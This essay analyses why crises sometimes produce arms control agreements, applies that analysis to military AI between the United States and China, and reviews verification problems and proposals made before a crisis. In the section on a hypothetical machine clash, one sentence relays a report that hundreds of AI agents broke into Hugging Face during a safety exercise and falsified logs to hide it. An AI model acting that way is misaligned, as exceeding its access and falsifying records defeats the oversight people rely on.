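A crisis can frighten governments and still leave them unsure what to agree on. Chernobyl and the collision near Hainan were both front-page news around the world, but Chernobyl led to two conventions within five months, while the collision led to no rules for 14 years. Several theories try to explain such differences, but they disagree about what matters most, and so about what governments would do after a crisis involving military AI.

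### What the theories predict

The American political scientist John Kingdon set out the best-known theory in 1984, in a book about how issues get onto a government's agenda. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it, the theory has three separate streams: problems, policies and politics. A policy window opens when the streams meet, that is, when people recognize a problem, a solution is ready and politicians are willing to act. A crisis supplies only the problem. Anyone who misses the window must, in Kingdon's words, "bide their time until the next opportunity comes along" (quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*).

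Suppose that when a crisis comes, there is a 50% chance that a workable proposal exists and, independently, a 20% chance that both governments are willing to deal. The chance of an agreement is then 10%. If experts raised the first figure to 90% by preparing drafts in advance, the chance of an agreement would rise to 18%, but drafting alone could never raise it above 20%.

The theory fits the 1963 hotline well, since both governments had already put the idea on paper. It fits less well elsewhere, because Kingdon studied policymaking in Washington, where a majority can outvote its opponents, and rival states cannot outvote each other. The Option Space treats the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a policy window for AI. Several countries set up AI safety institutes as a result, but the international summit that followed at Bletchley Park, in England, produced only a non-binding declaration.

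In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lamberth and Scharre look at the weapon instead. Whether states want a limit depends on how the weapon's military value compares with how horrible or destabilizing it seems. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet nearly every state has renounced chemical weapons while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals, because nuclear weapons are more useful to them. Whether states can keep to a limit depends on how clear it is, how many of them have to join, and whether each can obey it and verify that the others do.

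On this view, a crisis helps produce an agreement if it makes a weapon seem more horrible. But it may also show the weapon's value, as the first day of the Iran war did for Maven, and it doesn't make compliance easier to see. An accident can even destroy a limit that already exists. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held back from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler answered with the Blitz.

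Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals rarely agree to build fewer weapons when both could save money and keep the same balance of power. Fear of cheating does not fully explain it, since a state could let inspectors in to prove that it was complying. But inspectors who can spot a hidden weapon can also learn where a base is poorly defended.

A simplified version of their argument needs only a few numbers. Let *t* be the chance that inspectors catch a violation, G what a state gains by cheating undetected, and P what it loses if caught. Cheating does not pay when

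t ≥ G ÷ (G + P)

If G and P are equal, inspectors need at least a 50% chance of catching a cheat. Suppose the deal is worth 10 to the inspected state, and each 10 percentage points of detection exposes secrets worth 3. Inspections good enough to deter cheating would expose secrets worth 15, so the state refuses. If each 10 points exposed secrets worth only 1, the state would lose 5 and a deal would be possible.

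Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three contests that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraq obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the most successful limits covered battleships, which spies could monitor without inspections. In the example, a crisis could raise the value of a deal from 10 to 20 and make it acceptable, but if war also seems closer, the secrets become more valuable too.

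The remaining theory is about timing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that people cannot justify controlling a new technology because they do not yet know what harm it will do. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge's remedies included keeping several technical options open so that nobody comes to depend on just one.

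*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma is less disabling than it sounds. Industrial countries have controlled many kinds of pollution from new products because the chemistry was already familiar. But the article expects more trouble with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which describes AI well.

Military uses of AI are at different stages of Collingridge's sequence. Maven reportedly has more than 100,000 users, so any limit would already be hard to adopt. No government is known to have given AI the decision to launch nuclear weapons, so that use is still easy to give up. States rarely agree to limits this early, though. Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*, attributes this to secrecy. The leading state cannot see how close its rivals are, and by the time it finds out, both sides usually have the technology. Early limits appeal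 only to a leader that expects to lose its advantage soon.

### Five conditions, and the ozone layer

The Option Space compared several disasters and warnings, including Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Covid-19, and concluded that an international agreement is more likely when five conditions hold:

- an institution already exists that can bring governments together and draft a text
- the cause of the harm is clear
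- the harm crosses borders
- governments' political interests are aligned
- a technical or legal solution is available.

Its best example is the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Two chemists had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By then the UN Environment Programme had spent years preparing an agreement, and governments had signed a framework convention that March. The Reagan administration supported strong limits, and so did the chemical company DuPont, which expected to profit from substitutes. The protocol came 28 months after the report, and countries have since phased out 98% of these chemicals.

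The case fits the five conditions slightly less well than that account suggests. DuPont's main substitutes reached the market only around 1990. Scientists had a strong theory that CFCs caused the hole, but they did not announce the aircraft measurements that confirmed it until two weeks after the signing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole had not influenced the talks. If he was right, a decade of preparation contributed more to the protocol than the shock did.

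*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, and cites the protocol to show that governments can sometimes act swiftly. It contrasts this with climate change, where governments find it hard to act even though scientists broadly agree on the cause. The Option Space draws on only a few well-known cases and offers its conditions as a rough map, not a way to predict outcomes, but they still help identify what is missing.

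### A clash between American and Chinese machines

Suppose an American uncrewed vessel is patrolling the South China Sea when several Chinese drone boats approach. The American vessel's software classifies the approach as an attack and fires. The boats fire back, a missile goes astray and hits a Chinese frigate, and 30 sailors die. Each government says the other's machine fired first.

**An existing institution.** Washington and Beijing have held talks on maritime safety since 1998, and have non-binding rules for encounters between crewed ships and aircraft. In September 2026 they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The Geneva group on autonomous weapons deals only with humanitarian law, and any of its 128 members can block a decision. None of these arrangements has a trusted expert staff like the one the IAEA had in 1986. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic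 Complexities* finds that both governments also lack the domestic offices to develop and carry out AI agreements. China does have one obvious place for the subject, though, in its foreign ministry's arms control department, while the United States divides it among several agencies, according to The Straits Times.

**A clear cause.** Radar tracks and video might show which machine fired first, but not why. The cause could be a software error, false data from jamming, a commander's choice of an aggressive setting, or a direct order to attack. China would judge each of these very differently, but the evidence would be on American computers. Beijing would have little reason to believe records that Washington had selected, and the machine itself might have corrupted them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* relays a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models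 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done.

Radioactive fallout could be traced directly to a Soviet reactor, but the origin of Covid-19 became a political dispute, which The Option Space considers a serious barrier to cooperation. The cause of a clash between machines would probably be disputed too. Mistakes in decision support may be easier to trace, but only for the country that owns the database. The outdated record behind the Minab strike, for example, was still in the database afterwards.

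**Harm across borders.** A clash between two countries meets this condition by definition. But the harm from Chernobyl mattered because the fallout made many countries victims of the same accident, and in a clash each side would see the other as the attacker. The *Walker* collisions are a better comparison. They led to an agreement because both navies expected more collisions and neither wanted them. The United States and China may come to share that interest, since both plan to send large numbers of uncrewed vessels to sea.

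**Aligned politics** looks like the weakest condition for military AI. President Trump said in Shenzhen in November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China says that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers. Chris McGuire, the former US official, thinks the September summit's modest results may be close to the most that relations allow. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that verification details matter only once both sides are open to a deal in principle, which they do not seem to be. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile states will ever limit capabilities they consider critical.

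But politics can change faster than technology. In July 1963, Khrushchev accepted a test ban that his delegate had rejected the previous August. Jane Vaynman's new book *Enemies in Agreement*, as described by New Books Network (2026), argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

**An available solution.** Diplomats would have a good model for narrow rules, but no comparable model for limiting the software itself. Lamberth and Scharre propose an "autonomous incidents agreement" based on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It could set how close an uncrewed vessel may come to another ship and how the vessel must signal before using force.

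If the five conditions are a fair guide, such a clash would be more likely to produce rules for encounters at sea than any limit on weapons. It might also produce nothing for years, as the Hainan collision did.

### Checking a limit on software

Inspectors have no instrument that can do for AI what neutron measurements did for missiles under the 1987 INF Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons, since they carried different warheads. Any trained expert could check the result. Researchers are trying to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all specialists would accept.

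A drone that picks its own targets can look just like one that a pilot steers, so satellites are little help in verifying an agreement. Inspectors could ask to examine the code, but the owner could install a different version after they left, which is far quicker than building another missile. Inspectors could also learn how a targeting program recognizes a ship, which would make the program easier to fool, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is severe.

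Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, tested a version of this idea on 24 military technologies. They asked how easily outsiders can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely it is used across armed forces and the economy. Battleships are easy to recognize, so the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors. Nuclear fuel plants look much the same whether they serve power stations or bombs, but they are isolated enough that states can let inspectors in without exposing much else. Military and civilian satellites became hard to tell apart and essential to both armed forces and the economy, and American-Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it.

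They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Other countries could see whether an uncrewed ship kept its distance, whatever software it ran. However, they would discover a violation only after it had happened. Lamberth and Scharre add that states could ban a class of visible object, such as small armed drones, whether autonomous or not. Cold War treaties similarly limited missiles regardless of the warheads they carried.

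Monitoring devices could also report any change to a weapon's software, but a routine update on the eve of a conflict might then look like a breach and make the crisis worse. Limits on advanced chips would be easier to enforce, because training a leading model takes thousands of them, but they would become less effective over time. The computing needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a task that needs 16,000 chips today would need 1,000 in three years. Running a finished model also takes far less computing than training it, so a drone could use a model that its owner had trained before the limit took effect.

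None of these methods would show whether a general relies on a program's advice, or whether AI filters the data in an early-warning centre. Those uses matter most for nuclear stability, and a rival cannot observe them.

### What 128 agreements can and cannot show

Many arms control agreements have had no form of oversight. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database at Uppsala University in Sweden, and found that this was true of nearly 40% of them, or about 50. Others let states consult one another or report on themselves, and the strictest gave an independent body the right to confirm compliance.

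States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman would object that good inspections make trust unnecessary. The dates alone cannot settle this, because the end of the Cold War both increased trust and made military secrets less valuable to an enemy.

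The data are even less informative about crises. Wan and colleagues reported the kind of oversight and the decade, but not whether a crisis came first. A fair test would also need the crises and quiet periods that produced no agreement, which a database of agreements leaves out. States appear to have kept the 1995 ban on blinding lasers even though it has no inspectors, so a lack of oversight does not mean that an agreement failed. The analysis came out of a two-day research event, and its categories may change on closer study.

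### Proposals for acting before a shock

Several proposals could be adopted without waiting for a crisis. The most detailed ones for the United States and China come from a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The dialogue has met since October 2019, according to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the group's survival to mutual interest rather than trust. Neither government has publicly endorsed the dialogue's latest proposals, which are the first three in this table.

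| Proposal | Danger it addresses | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Military hotline for AI incidents | An accident that looks like an attack | The United States and China |
| Ban on AI-initiated attacks on nuclear command networks | An automated cyber exchange that turns nuclear | The United States and China, and later other nuclear powers |
| Shared definition of human control | A promise that each side reads differently | The United States and China |
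| Treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers | Harm to civilians and the spread of the weapons | Any group of willing states |
| Research on verification | Secret cheating on a future agreement | Nobody at first, then the states under inspection |
| G20 compact on AI | Loss of human control and hidden incidents | The G20's members, including the United States, China and Russia |

A hotline is useful only if someone answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take their American counterparts' calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University wrote that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. An exchange of fire between automated systems could be over in minutes. The two governments could reduce the delay by agreeing on a few standard messages,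 such as "this was not ordered", that duty officers could send without permission.

Companies own most advanced AI, which would further complicate the AI incident channel agreed in September. Paul Triolo, a specialist on China's technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Berkowitz reported that the White House said in September that the two governments' new dialogue would meet by November.

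The proposed ban on AI-initiated cyberattacks on nuclear command networks would be almost impossible to verify, because a country that finds an intruder in its network cannot tell whether a person or a program started the attack. The damage would also be the same either way. A ban on all cyberattacks against these networks would be clearer, and Lamberth and Scharre find that armed forces keep to complete bans better than to partial ones. But governments would have to give up a wartime option and perhaps some spying. Even the narrower ban could do some good, because each government would have to tell its own cyber forces which operations need a person's approval.

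Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of human control so that the United States and China cannot use the same words for different levels of autonomy. The November understanding between Trump and Xi shows the need for one. The understanding appears in no written statement, according to VOA, and Udinmwen notes that nobody has settled what counts as a major military action. Both armed forces will probably object that the vagueness is useful, because neither knows how much autonomy it will want in five years. They may find it easier to define human control over nuclear weapons, which the two countries' presidents accepted in principle in 2024. In May, CNAS (2026) proposed that working-level experts discuss AI in nuclear operations.

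Wan and colleagues recommend negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons the way the Oslo process negotiated one on cluster munitions, with an agreed goal, a deadline, decisions by vote and a role for campaign groups. Willing states could start at once. The main objection is that the countries most likely to use these weapons would stay out, and states mostly obey the laws of war when their enemies do. James Morrow, whose study of 48 wars Lamberth and Scharre cite, concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". Such a treaty might make autonomous attacks on people less acceptable, but it would do little about a crisis between Washington and Beijing.

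Research on verification can proceed without a treaty. Scientists might, for instance, find a way to prove that a program obeys a rule without revealing the rest of its code. Perry World House sees an advantage in AI's commercial origins because companies' standards and tests are already partly public, so an agreement could refer to them. The nuclear test ban suggests that research can help later negotiations, even if sceptics can object that it gives governments an excuse to put off decisions. In 1976 an international group of scientists began designing a seismic network to detect underground explosions, and tested it repeatedly over the next two decades. When the politics changed in the 1990s, negotiators of a complete test ban had a working system to build on. They finished the treaty in 1996, although it has still not taken effect.

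Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said on 30 November 2026 that it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 is small enough for leaders to talk and includes the United States, China, Russia and India. But none of the four subjects is specific to weapons, and the G20 works by consensus, so a text that all its members could accept might contain very little. Disclosure of incidents could be the most useful part for military AI, if governments applied it to their armed forces.

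### Waiting for a crisis, and acting in haste after one

Some people expect a disaster to produce the agreement that diplomacy has not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that deadly AI mistakes will keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Liao regards this as a reason to prepare, and wants experts to work out in detail, before anyone has "paid a terrible price", how an AI error could start or widen a war.

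Relying on a crisis is reckless when the crisis could become a nuclear war. Suppose that each serious crisis has a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war, a 20% chance of leading to a good agreement, and a 75% chance of changing nothing. The chance that war comes before an agreement is then 5 ÷ (5 + 20), or 20%. The numbers are invented, but waiting is safe only if the chance of war is tiny compared with the chance of an agreement. The Cold War agreements make crises look more productive than they are, because people can study only the crises they survived.

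Rinehart (2025) argues in *The Value of Waiting* that governments that rush to keep up with a new technology may regulate the wrong thing, so they often do better to wait and see where problems arise. He was writing about AI bills in the United States, where a legislature can correct a mistake fairly easily. The argument is weaker for nuclear command, where the first problem could be a catastrophe that leaves no chance to correct the mistake.

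It is stronger as a warning about what governments do after a disaster. When the *Titanic* sank in 1912, it had lifeboats for only about half the people on board. In 1915 the US Congress passed a law that required ships to carry more. That July the owners of the *Eastland*, an excursion steamer with a history of instability, added boats and rafts to its upper decks. Three weeks later the ship rolled over at its dock in Chicago, killing 844 people. The historian George Hilton blamed the extra weight.

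Governments could make a similar mistake after a clash between machines. A ban on all automatic fire would leave ships unable to stop incoming missiles. A rule that a person must approve every shot might only add an officer who presses a button every few seconds without time to judge. Diplomats and engineers who had tested such rules in exercises would be less likely to adopt them in a panic.

An expiry date can also limit the damage from a bad rule. In 1899 governments banned dropping explosives from balloons for only five years, because they expected the technology to improve. When they met again in 1907, several major powers would not renew the ban, and in 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane.
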